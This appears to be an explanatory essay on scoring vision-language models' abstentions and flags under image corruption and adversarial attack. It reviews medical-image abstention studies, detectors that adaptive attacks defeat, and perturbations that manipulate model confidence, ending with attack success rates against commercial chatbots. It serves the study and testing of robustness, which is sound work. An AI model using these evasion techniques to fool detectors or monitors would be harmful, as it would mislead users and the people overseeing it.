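Stating the threshold also makes comparisons fairer. If the test doesn't reveal the penalty for a wrong answer, a model's score depends partly on whether its default level of caution happens to suit that penalty. Dong and colleagues asked only for a description, so the difference between Bing Chat's 30 rejections and GPT-4V's zero may partly reflect different default thresholds for declining. GPT-4V might have rejected some images if the prompt had asked it to answer only when 90% sure. A study could test this by running the same adversarial images with several stated thresholds. A model that follows the threshold should decline more often as it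 rises, and be right more often when it answers.

But no test can determine the value of $c$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. It instead uses explicitly stated thresholds, which may be arbitrary. It also acknowledges that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how bad each error is. This matters more under attack, because an answer the attacker chose may do much more harm than a random mistake.

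### How biometric tests report a lack of response

Testers of fingerprint readers and face scanners face a similar problem. A fake finger may fool the reader, or the reader may detect it as a fake, or the reader may not react at all. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), keeps the last outcome apart from the errors:

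| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate | Fakes that the detector classifies as genuine |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate | Genuine users whom the detector classifies as attackers |
| Attack presentation non-response rate | Fakes that get no response |
| Bona fide presentation non-response rate | Genuine users who get no response |

The standard's example of non-response is a fingerprint system that doesn't register a fake because the fake isn't realistic enough. The system hasn't accepted the fake, but it hasn't recognised an attack either, so counting the case as a detection would overstate how well it detects attacks. The non-response rate for genuine users shows whether the system also fails to register them. Measuring this rate is like counting a chatbot's abstentions on clean images, although a chatbot that abstains still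 replies.

Undated slides from NIST, the US standards agency, divide the outcomes further. They have separate categories for fakes that got no response, fakes that yielded only a low-quality sample, and fakes that matched or failed to match the stored fingerprint.

The reason for a rejection can be as hard to establish as it was with Bard. *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), the Czech edition of the standard, describes an iris camera that fails to capture a fake eye. From the outside, a tester can't tell whether the camera rejected the eye because of a check for fakes or an ordinary quality check. Under the standard, testers of such devices therefore record only whether the device captured a sample.

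Testers also need to state what the attacker wanted. A rejection defeats an impostor, who wants the system to accept him as someone else, but it may suit a concealer, who wants to avoid being recognized as himself. ISO/IEC gives the example of a person who is forced to unlock his own device and uses a fake to keep it locked. Someone who perturbs a photograph so that a chatbot will refuse to describe it is like the concealer. Each abstention is a success for that attacker, and the only harm is what the user loses by not getting a description.

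The standard does include a combined figure, which is the sum of the rate at which the system accepts impostors and the rate at which it rejects genuine users. This figure weights the two rates equally, but a bank or an airport can use the separate rates to apply its own weights.

ISO/IEC also warns against averaging over kinds of attack. Suppose one system always detects nine kinds of fake but never detects a tenth kind, while another detects 85% of every kind. The first has the better average, at 90%, but an attacker who learns of the tenth kind can get past it every time.

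### A results table for chatbots

An evaluator of vision-language models could do the same by publishing the number of replies in each class for clean, corrupted and attacked images, and then the loss at several costs of a refusal. The table below does this for two invented models, using 100 images in each condition. The columns for attacked images match the two models in the panda example, one of which sometimes abstains while the other always gives a specific description.

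| | Cautious: clean | Cautious: corrupted | Cautious: attacked | Bold: clean | Bold: corrupted | Bold: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93 | 62 | 40 | 95 | 80 | 60 |
| Correct with a flag | 1 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague | 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention citing noise | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 3 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Attacker's chosen answer | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
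| **Loss at $c = 0$** | 3 | 8 | 22 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| **Loss at $c = 0.1$** | 3.3 | 9.6 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| **Loss at $c = 0.5$** | 4.5 | 16 | 37 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| **Loss at $c = 1$** | 6 | 24 | 52 | 5 | 20 | 40 |

The loss adds 1 for each wrong answer, including the answer the attacker wanted, and $c$ for each abstention or vague description. Under attack, the two models have equal loss at $c = 0.6$. Giving vague descriptions the same weight as abstentions is a judgement, since a vague description may contain something useful but doesn't warn the user. A reader who disagrees can recompute the loss from the counts, which isn't possible when a study publishes only an attack success rate.

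Policy refusals would need their own row, or the evaluator could leave out images likely to provoke them. Each attack and each perturbation budget should have its own column, both for ISO/IEC's reason and because Chen and colleagues' cut-off has no effect unless the test includes small perturbations.

Damage matters most in the corrupted columns, because blur and compression have no perturbation budget to measure it by. An evaluator could instead ask people what each image shows, then multiply the penalty for abstaining by the share who answer correctly. If six out of ten people succeed, the penalty would be $0.6c$, and if nobody does, it would be zero. The penalty for a wrong answer would still be 1. Suppose that, on average, 40% of people could identify the ten corrupted images on which the cautious model abstained, and everyone could identify the six it described vaguely. At $c = 0.5$,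 the model's loss on corrupted images would fall from 16 to 13.

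## Do models flag the right images?

Flagging or declining an image is evidence of robustness only if the model does it more often for damaged images than for clean ones. Bing Chat declined 30% of Dong and colleagues' adversarial images and 1% of the clean ones, so a refusal was some evidence that the image was adversarial.

People disagree about which images a model should decline. On the strict view, it should decline only images that people can't read either. Under Chow's rule, it should decline any image it is too likely to get wrong, even if a person could read it. By either standard, a model should rarely decline clean images and should decline more often as the damage increases.

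To check this, an evaluator needs these figures for the same model:

- how often it flags or declines clean images, where every flag is a false alarm;
- how often it flags or declines corrupted images, at several levels of severity;
- how often it flags or declines adversarial images, at several perturbation budgets;
- how accurate it is on the images it answers, and how accurate it would be if it had to answer them all.

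Published studies cover only parts of this list. Dong and colleagues counted refusals on clean and adversarial images only. REVAL used clean, corrupted and adversarial images, but its scores don't separate refusals from mistakes. Two other studies, from 2025 and 2026, counted refusals at increasing levels of corruption, but neither used adversarial images.

### Noise, blur and compression

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, put 78 questions about pictures to GPT-4V, Google's Gemini Pro Vision and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. Of these, 36 were easy, 29 were tricky questions about scenes in Japan, and 13 asked for a count, such as the number of birds in a flock. The models saw each picture in its original form and with random noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression, at five severities each. Each model therefore received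 each question 16 times, for 3,744 queries in total. The researchers checked the answers by hand.

Except in the counting task, the prompt also asked for a confidence between 0 and 100%. A model could therefore respond to damage by refusing or by lowering its confidence. To see whether the confidence figures meant anything, the researchers sorted the answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

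$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in a bin, $n$ is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and 60% of those are right, and gives the other half with 70% confidence and 50% of those are right, the error is 25 points.

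On the easy questions, average confidence was higher than accuracy for every model, corruption and severity. Accuracy fell as the damage increased, but confidence barely changed. The calibration error rose most steeply for Claude and Gemini under noise, and only slightly under blur and compression. On the tricky questions, it rose clearly under all three corruptions. For example, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, but at the second level of noise it answered with the same confidence that there was nothing unusual on the sheep. When asked where a bridge in Kyoto was, Claude eventually answered Lake Como in Italy as the blur increased, but its stated confidence never fell below 60%.

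Refusals followed the damage better than confidence did, since they came mainly at the higher severities. They also depended on the type of damage. On the easy questions, all three models refused at similar rates under noise and very rarely under compression, which was also the mildest of the three corruptions. Under blur, GPT-4V refused much more often than the other two. Borszukovszki and colleagues write that the models recognised heavy blur more readily than noise, which sometimes led to answers unrelated to the picture. In some cases the models took a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting. (The paper's ethics section says instead that GPT-4V detects noise but not other corruptions, which is hard to square with its refusal rates.)

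GPT-4V also rejected none of the adversarial images in Dong and colleagues' test. The prompts were different, so the comparison is loose, but it raises the possibility that a model can detect blur well and still miss attacks.

The models almost never refused to count. Out of 208 queries each, GPT-4V refused nine times, Gemini twice and Claude never. The prompt asked for a 95% confidence range, but in most conditions fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained the true number. One question asked for the number of bamboo trees in a photograph that doesn't show their trunks, so nobody could count them. Each model got that question 16 times, so even if all nine of GPT-4V's refusals were on it, GPT-4V still answered it seven times.

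Eight of Gemini's refusals on the easy and tricky questions occurred because the images conflicted with its safety settings, although none of them was explicit. The researchers think Gemini most likely misclassified badly distorted images as explicit. Like Bard's mistaken refusals, these are policy refusals rather than reports that an image is illegible, although the distortion probably triggered them.

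### Leaving refusals out of the accuracy

Borszukovszki and colleagues marked refusals as neither right nor wrong. A refusal doesn't answer the question, but they consider it the desired behaviour when an image is too distorted. They therefore measured accuracy and calibration only on the questions that each model answered.

As in the panda example, leaving refusals out can raise measured accuracy without a single extra right answer. Whether the result is higher than if the model had answered everything depends on which questions it refuses. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy when it has to answer everything, $q$ the share of questions it refuses, and $r$ the share of those refused questions that it would have got right. Then its accuracy on the questions it answers is

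$$\frac{A - qr}{1 - q}$$

which is higher than $A$ exactly when $r < A$, that is, when the model refuses questions it is worse at than average. Refusing at random leaves the figure unchanged.

Suppose a model would get 20 of 36 questions right if it had to answer them all. It refuses 12, of which it would have got 2 right:

| How the scorer treats refusals | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
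| The model may not refuse | 20 of 36 | 56% |
| Refusals count as wrong | 18 of 36 | 50% |
| Refusals are left out | 18 of 24 | 75% |

The rise from 56% to 75% reflects a real skill, because the model declined questions it would mostly have got wrong. But the 75% alone doesn't show that a third of the questions went unanswered, or that the user got fewer right answers than before. Refusals can also improve calibration by removing wrong answers the model would have given with high confidence.

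Borszukovszki and colleagues acknowledge both effects. GPT-4V had the best calibration of the three models, but it also refused the most on the tricky questions and under blur, so some of its lead probably comes from the questions it skipped. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because on the easy questions the models refused at similar rates under noise and still differed in calibration. Separating the two causes would require a second run in which the models have to answer.

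### Medical images that fade to black

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, came closer to such a test. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions about medical pictures, with an extra option for "I don't know" and an instruction to choose it when the model couldn't answer with confidence. The pictures were retinal photographs to grade for diabetic eye disease, photographs of skin lesions to classify, and radiology images with yes-or-no questions. On clean pictures, the models chose the extra option this often:

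| Model | Retina | Skin | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, a medical model from Google | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-Med, another medical model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, a general model | 100.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% |

Ovis declined every clean retinal photograph, so it did no better on them than the model that refuses everything. LLaVA-Med gave nearly the same answer for every picture. Only MedGemma gave enough reliable answers to study further.

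For MedGemma, the researchers selected clean pictures that it classified correctly and with little uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities $p_k$ that the model gave to the options:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

An image qualified if $H$ was below 0.30, which with two options means the model gave one of them a probability of at least 91%. The sample included up to 64 images for each correct answer, totaling 256 retinal, 346 skin and 128 radiology images. Each image was then degraded with 13 increasing levels of noise, and separately of blur, before being replaced with an all-black image.

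Hao and Floresca define a breaking point for each series. It is the first level at which the share of confident right answers falls to what a model could score by always giving the same answer. That score is 25% for the retinal set, 18.5% for skin and 50% for radiology. If MedGemma's abstentions followed the loss of evidence, many should have appeared by then:

| Pictures and damage | Right at the breaking point | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained on a black image |
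|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, noise | 27% | 38% | 35% | 100% |
| Retina, blur | 7% | 9% | 84% | 100% |
| Skin, noise | 36% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Skin, blur | 35% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| Radiology, noise | 67% | 17% | 16% | 12% |
| Radiology, blur | 67% | 20% | 13% | 12% |

At the breaking point, the same model thus abstained on most blurred retinal images but on no images of skin lesions. Across all levels of damage, it chose "I don't know" for 0.4% of the skin images. Its uncertainty wasn't a reliable sign of error either. From the breaking point to the last level of blur, 78.5% of its wrong answers about skin had an entropy below 0.30, so a filter using that threshold would have missed most of them.

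The breaking point depends on MedGemma's own results, not on whether a doctor could still read the image, so some of its answers there may have been justified, as Hao and Floresca acknowledge. The figures also depend on the reference score used to define the breaking point. With a different score, the breaking point for blurred retinas comes earlier and abstention there drops from 84% to 28%, but the contrast between retinas and skin remains.

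### Pictures with nothing in them

A black image is easier to score than a blurred one because nobody has to judge whether it is still readable. Any description other than that nothing is visible is a guess. MedGemma still diagnosed actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage, for all 346 black images in the skin set. In the radiology set, it answered "no" to 81 questions and "yes" to 32, and declined 15. It declined more often at one of the heavier levels of blur, where it declined 43% of the same questions.

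Some of these guesses were right. For 37 of the 128 radiology questions, MedGemma gave the right answer at every level of noise and for the black image, and in 34 of those cases the answer was "no". A test of robust accuracy would count the answers at high noise as successes, although the model didn't need the picture to give them.

The researchers also worked out what MedGemma would have answered on the black images without the option to abstain. In radiology, it would have got 92 of 128 questions right (72%), including 11 of the 15 it declined (73%). By the formula above, abstentions like these should leave accuracy almost unchanged, and MedGemma got 81 of the 113 questions it did answer right (also 72%). Abstaining was a reasonable reply to a black image, but MedGemma was no more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong than ones it would have got right.

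Other researchers have left the image out of the prompt. Hao and Floresca cite three such studies of medical questions, all from 2026, in which models remained overconfident. In one, Ben-Levi and colleagues offered no option to abstain, and Ovis gave enough substantive answers about radiology to supply 235 examples of answers that didn't depend on the image. With an "I don't know" option, Ovis declined nearly all the radiology questions even when the image was included. The prompts and the selection of questions also differed, but the contrast suggests that an option to abstain can matter more than whether the image is included.

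### How diagnosis and wording change the abstentions

As noise increased, MedGemma failed differently on healthy and diseased retinas. For 53 of the 64 healthy ones, it went straight from the right answer to steady abstention. For most diseased ones (67% to 95%, depending on the grade), it gave a wrong grade first and abstained only at higher levels of noise. At the breaking point, it labelled 36 of the 192 diseased retinas healthy. An overall abstention rate doesn't show that patients with diseased retinas, who are most at risk from a wrong answer, were also more likely to get one before the model began to abstain.

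Moving the "I don't know" option had an even larger effect. In the main experiment it came last. The researchers repeated the retinal test with the option first and then in the middle, and measured abstention at the original breaking points:

| Retinal pictures | Option last | Option first | Option in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, at the breaking point | 35% | 0% | about 14% |
| Blur, at the breaking point | 84% | 17% | 91% |
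| Black image | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The perfect result on black retinal images therefore disappears when the options are reordered. The order also affected MedGemma's answers to 120 clean radiology questions. It answered "no" to 66% of them in the original order and "yes" to 78% in the reverse order.

MedGemma rarely abstained when the question was damaged instead of the image. When the researchers replaced half the letters of the radiology questions at random, accuracy fell to 44% but abstention rose only to 13%. When they replaced every word of the question with a row of Xs, it still answered 97% of the time.

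These results come from one model with about four billion parameters, tested on closed questions and synthetic damage, so they don't establish how large commercial assistants behave. They do show that an abstention rate measured with one prompt may depend as much on the prompt as on the images.

### Warning the model

If models miss damage because they don't expect it, a warning in the prompt might help. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, tried this on LLaVA with adversarial images at a budget of 8/255. They put one of four texts before the request for a caption and scored the captions against human ones. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter version under the strongest of their three attacks:

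| Text before the request | Adversarial images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 119.0 |
| The image could be adversarially perturbed | 91.5 | 112.8 |
| The image is adversarially perturbed | 54.1 | 64.1 |
| A string of 50 random characters | 94.6 | 120.9 |
| A sentence about clouds over an ancient city | 88.5 | 108.0 |

The cautious warning did very well, but random characters did slightly better, so the model can't have benefited much from what the warning said. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models pay more attention to their inputs when they struggle to relate those inputs to each other. A simpler possibility is that the attack had tuned the pixels to the original prompt, so any additional text disrupted the attack. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

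Telling the model that the image was definitely perturbed cut its caption score on clean images by almost half. The larger, 13-billion-parameter version showed no such loss, and all four texts raised its score under attack from 7 to between 111 and 115.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) repeated the experiment with a stronger attack. The attack optimises against several human captions instead of one, then runs again at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed. When the prompt contained no warning, it cut ordinary LLaVA's average caption score from 100 to about 1. The warnings and the random texts raised this score slightly at most. They did help versions of LLaVA whose image encoders had been trained on adversarial images, as one would expect if a prompt can't restore content that the encoder has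 already lost.

Caption scores can't show whether a warning makes a model flag the right images. A warned model might flag more adversarial images specifically, or it might flag more images of every kind. To tell these apart, an evaluator would have to give the same warning with clean, corrupted and adversarial images and count the flags on each. The smaller LLaVA's caption scores on clean images fell sharply after the definite warning, which could mean that it flagged clean images too or that it wrote worse captions.

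### How many flags mark an attack

Even a model that flags attacked images far more often than clean ones can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Take Bing Chat's rates of 30% and 1%, and suppose that one image in 1,000 is adversarial. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged image is adversarial is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.30}{0.001 \times 0.30 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.029$$

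Out of 100,000 images, 100 are adversarial, and the model flags 30 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 3% of the flags mark an attack. The result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Share of images under attack | Share of flags that mark an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in a balanced test | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

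A laboratory test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images makes flags look much more informative than they would be in ordinary use. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that an image is clean. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the chance that an unflagged image is adversarial falls only from 0.1% before the model replies to 0.07% afterward.

The false alarm rate is also hard to measure precisely. If Bing Chat's 1% was one clean image out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, the share of flags that mark an attack could then be anywhere from 0.5% to 54%, even if the 30% flag rate on adversarial images is exact. An evaluator would need thousands of clean images to narrow that range. A model that flags more images could also catch more attacks while lowering this share. If a warning raised the flag rate to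 60% on adversarial images and 5% on clean ones, the share would fall from 3% to about 1%.

This calculation leaves out ordinary corruption, which is probably much more common than attacks. Suppose another 2% of the images are badly blurred and the model flags half of those. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 30 adversarial, 1,000 blurred and 979 clean ones. Only 1.5% of the flagged images are adversarial, but 51% are damaged, either by an attack or by blur.

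## Do flags survive an attacker who plans for them?

An attacker who wants a false description has a reason to avoid flags, because a remark about noise may make the user suspicious. But the attacks on chatbots described so far were designed only to change the description, not to keep the model from noticing the perturbation. A flag may therefore show only that the attacker did not try to avoid one.

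A model may stop flagging attacked images for two reasons. The attack may get stronger, as when M-Attack's added detail replaced vague replies with descriptions of the target. Or the attacker may use an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, and search only for images the model won't flag. The clearest evidence on adaptive attacks comes from image classifiers.

### Ten detectors and their attackers

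By 2017, researchers had largely failed to make networks classify adversarial images correctly, and many hoped detecting them would be easier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. Some were extra networks trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Others looked for unusual statistical patterns in the pixels or the network's inner layers, or checked whether the answer changed when random parts of the network were switched off.

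Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. One doesn't know there is a detector. Another knows everything about it, including its weights. The third knows how the detector works but has to train a copy on different images.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers suggested even against the attacker who didn't know about them, often because the original tests had used weaker attacks. These are the results for three of the ten:

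| Detector and images | Older, weaker attacks | Stronger attack, unaware of the detector | Attack with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, handwritten digits | Nearly 100% detected | 98.5% detected | Succeeds 100% of the time |
| Second network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 99% detected | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | Defeats the detector completely |
| Random parts switched off, handwritten digits | 96% detected, with under 1% false alarms | 75% detected | Succeeds 98% of the time |

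The detector in the first row caught almost every image from an attacker who didn't know about it, but an attacker who did know evaded it every time with perturbations only about 10% larger. Carlini and Wagner measured size by the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, not by the largest change to any pixel. Keeping the weights secret hardly helped, since an attacker who trained his own copy succeeded 98% of the time.

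Another detector worked because of a quirk in the data. The border of a handwritten digit image is almost always perfectly black, and typical attacks brightened it slightly. A statistical test of the pixels detected this, but the same test found no difference on CIFAR-10. A chatbot's flags could depend on a similar side effect, such as a texture that only some attack methods leave behind.

The detector that switched off random parts of the network was the hardest to beat. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the problem to how the attack measured progress, corrected it and then succeeded 98% of the time. Anyone who had stopped after the first attempt would have greatly overestimated the detector. It did make attacks harder, since on CIFAR-10 the perturbations had to be about five times as large as for an undefended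 network, but they were still too small to see.

Carlini and Wagner also ask researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches at a false alarm rate of 1%. Bing Chat's rejection rates fit that format, but they come from an attack that wasn't designed to avoid rejection.

### Why a good detector implies a good classifier

The failure of ten detectors doesn't prove that the next one will fail, but Tramèr (2021) gave a more general reason to doubt new detectors. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, he proved that a detector that withstands attacks up to a budget $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that never abstains and withstands attacks up to $\epsilon/2$.

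Here a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It withstands attack on a photograph if it labels the clean version correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each version within $\epsilon$. This is close to the first view's standard for a defence.

The new classifier first runs the detector. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

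Suppose a detector withstands attacks of up to 16 levels on $x$, a photograph of a panda. An attacker changes $x$ by at most 8 levels to produce $\hat{x}$, which the detector rejects.

1. The clean photograph is within 8 levels of $\hat{x}$, and the detector labels it, so the search always finds something.
2. The search may stop at a different image, $x'$, also within 8 levels of $\hat{x}$. That image can't be more than 16 levels from the clean photograph:

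$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le 8 + 8 = 16$$

3. Within 16 levels of the clean photograph, the detector always answers "panda" or rejects. It didn't reject $x'$, so its label for $x'$ must be "panda".

If the detector had labelled $\hat{x}$ instead of rejecting it, the label would also have been "panda", for the same reason. The classifier is therefore right for any change the attacker makes within 8 levels. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

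Nobody could run this search in practice. With changes of up to 8 levels in either direction, each colour value has up to 17 possibilities, so the number of possible versions of a 224 by 224 pixel image has about 185,000 digits. Tramèr argues that the result matters anyway, because classifiers' robustness seems to be limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. We should therefore be as sceptical of a claim to have built a very good detector as of a claim to have built the corresponding classifier. For example, a detector that withstands attack on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 implies that a classifier can do the same at 4/255. The best classifier he knew of withstood attack on about 79% of images at 4/255.

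He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he used a cautious lower bound:

$$\text{robust accuracy with rejection} \ge 1 - (\text{clean error} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed attacks})$$

For 12 of the 14, the claimed results implied a classifier better than any then available. These are five of the 14:

| Year of detector | Images | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
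|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

Only the detector in the fourth row makes a claim that existing classifiers could match.

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these papers tested only fixed attacks. But an adaptive test isn't always enough. A 2021 detector was tested against an adaptive attack, yet its CIFAR-10 results implied a robust accuracy of at least 56% where the best classifier reached 10%. On handwritten digits, the attack was allowed to change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. At that distance an attacker can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could be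 expected to catch, so the adaptive attack must have missed some easy successes.

The proof also works in reverse. A classifier that withstands attacks up to $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector that withstands them up to $\epsilon$, by rejecting any image with a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. So the option to abstain roughly doubles the attack budget a model can withstand. Laidlaw and Feizi's bound gives the same factor, because an abstention threshold of $\epsilon/2$ limits the adversarial error to $F(\epsilon/2)$, as halving the budget would without abstention. Systems with mathematical guarantees also fit the pattern. On CIFAR-10, one classifier guarantees 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 without abstaining, and one detector guarantees 37% at 8/255.

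This narrows the gap between the first two views. A model that meets the lenient standard at 16 levels against every possible attack has, in principle, the information to meet the strict standard at 8. If a model declines many perturbed images but can't describe even very slightly perturbed ones, a better attack will probably get wrong answers from it.

The theorem doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, and Tramèr accepts that a surprising claim could turn out to be a real breakthrough. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that place a patch over part of the picture, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the inequality in step 2. It concerns the worst image within the budget, which an attacker without access to the model's weights may never find. Flags could still stop many of the images that such an attacker does find.

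### Two models that have to agree

*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2024) tests Multi-Shield, a detector that uses text as well as images. An ordinary classifier labels the picture, and CLIP separately picks the caption that fits best, such as "Picture of a parrot". Multi-Shield gives the label if the two agree and abstains if they don't.

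In the ordinary test, the attacker targets only the classifier, so CLIP usually still recognises the parrot and the two models disagree. In the adaptive test, the attacker knows everything about both models and has to make them give the same wrong label. The perturbation budget is 8/255 in both tests.

Villani and colleagues count abstentions under attack as successes, but they also publish the abstention rate, so the other outcomes follow by subtraction:

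| Classifier and images | Ordinary: right | Ordinary: abstained | Ordinary: wrong | Adaptive: right | Adaptive: abstained | Adaptive: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 91.8% | 8.2% | 20.0% | 0.4% | 79.6% |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 59.5% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 62.9% | 0.7% | 36.4% |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 25.9% | 63.5% | 10.6% | 29.7% | 2.8% | 67.5% |
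| Standard, Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.3% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 67.1% | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Standard, Food-101 (dishes) | 0.0% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 48.2% | 26.2% | 25.6% |

Most abstentions disappear under the adaptive attack. Villani and colleagues tested 22 combinations of classifier and image set. The abstention rate was at most 6.8% in 19 of them and between 12% and 26% in the three that used pictures of food.

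Multi-Shield still helped, but mainly because more of its answers were right. The Caltech-101 classifier labelled only 0.3% of attacked images correctly without it, compared with 67.1% with it when the attacker had to fool both models. Villani and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fooling both at once. They may be right, but their attack on either of the CLIP models alone succeeded every time. A better joint attack might do more damage, as with Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the random detector.

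The ordinary test also ranked the defenses misleadingly. On the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, an older detector called Deep Neural Rejection withstood 96.1% of ordinary attacks, compared with 91.9% for Multi-Shield. Under adaptive attack, Deep Neural Rejection's score fell to zero and Multi-Shield's to 20.2%.

Tramèr's check would have raised doubts about the ordinary result in advance. In the first row of the table, Multi-Shield gave wrong answers on 8.2% of attacked images and failed on 7.3% of clean ones, which implies a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 84.5%. A classifier with that accuracy at 4/255 would have beaten the 79% he cites. (The comparison is loose, because that 79% is for a classifier trained without outside data and CLIP learned from a huge collection of pictures and captions.)

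### Perturbations that change only the confidence

A developer could also make a model abstain automatically when its confidence is low, as Chow's rule requires. An attacker would then need to control the model's confidence score as well as its answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, found that perturbations could change this score without changing the answer.

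Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, to which they had full access. They changed each pixel by at most 8 levels, and the reply had to stay identical character for character. The attack lowered the model's confidence when its answer was right and raised it when the answer was wrong. They measured confidence in seven ways, including by the probability the model gave to the words of its answer and with small networks that read its internal state.

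Each measure's score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure scores 0.5. On clean images, the median score of the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. Under attack, the median was 0.09 or lower in all 12 combinations of model and question set, so wrong answers nearly always had the higher confidence.

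This attacker knew which answers were right. An attacker without that knowledge can use the model's confidence on the clean image as a guide, pushing high values down and low values up. For the two measures tested this way, the score still fell below 0.5, to between 0.26 and 0.46.

Suppose a system accepts answers with at least 80% confidence. An attack can cause a false alarm by lowering the confidence of a right answer from 90% to 60%, or remove a justified abstention by raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 60% to 90%. In one test, Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, it let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped. On one set of questions, the accuracy of a model's accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, whereas accepting every answer would have given 50%.

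Training a more robust measure of confidence didn't solve the problem, because the measures that resisted the attack were also less informative. Checking the answers with a separate model worked only when the attacker had no access to that model. The check became less reliable when the attacker could query the model, and its reliability collapsed when he had full access.

The wrong answers in this study were the models' own mistakes. To make a model describe a panda as a fire engine, an attacker would need one perturbation that both changes the description and keeps the confidence high, which may be harder. The main results also leave out confidence that a model states in words, so they are stronger evidence against relying on automatic thresholds than against relying on a chatbot's written remark that an image is noisy.

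### How current models reply to stronger attacks

For current commercial models, the published success rates limit how often the models can have abstained, even where nobody counted. Under the scoring rule that Zhao and colleagues use, an abstention almost never counts as a successful attack, so the share of replies that missed the target is a ceiling on the abstention rate. These ceilings come from 100 images at a budget of 16 levels, for the older SSA-CWA attack and two versions of M-Attack-V2:

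| Model | SSA-CWA | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, built on two more open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 40% | 27% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 39% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% | 24% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 74% | 2% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 5% | 1% |

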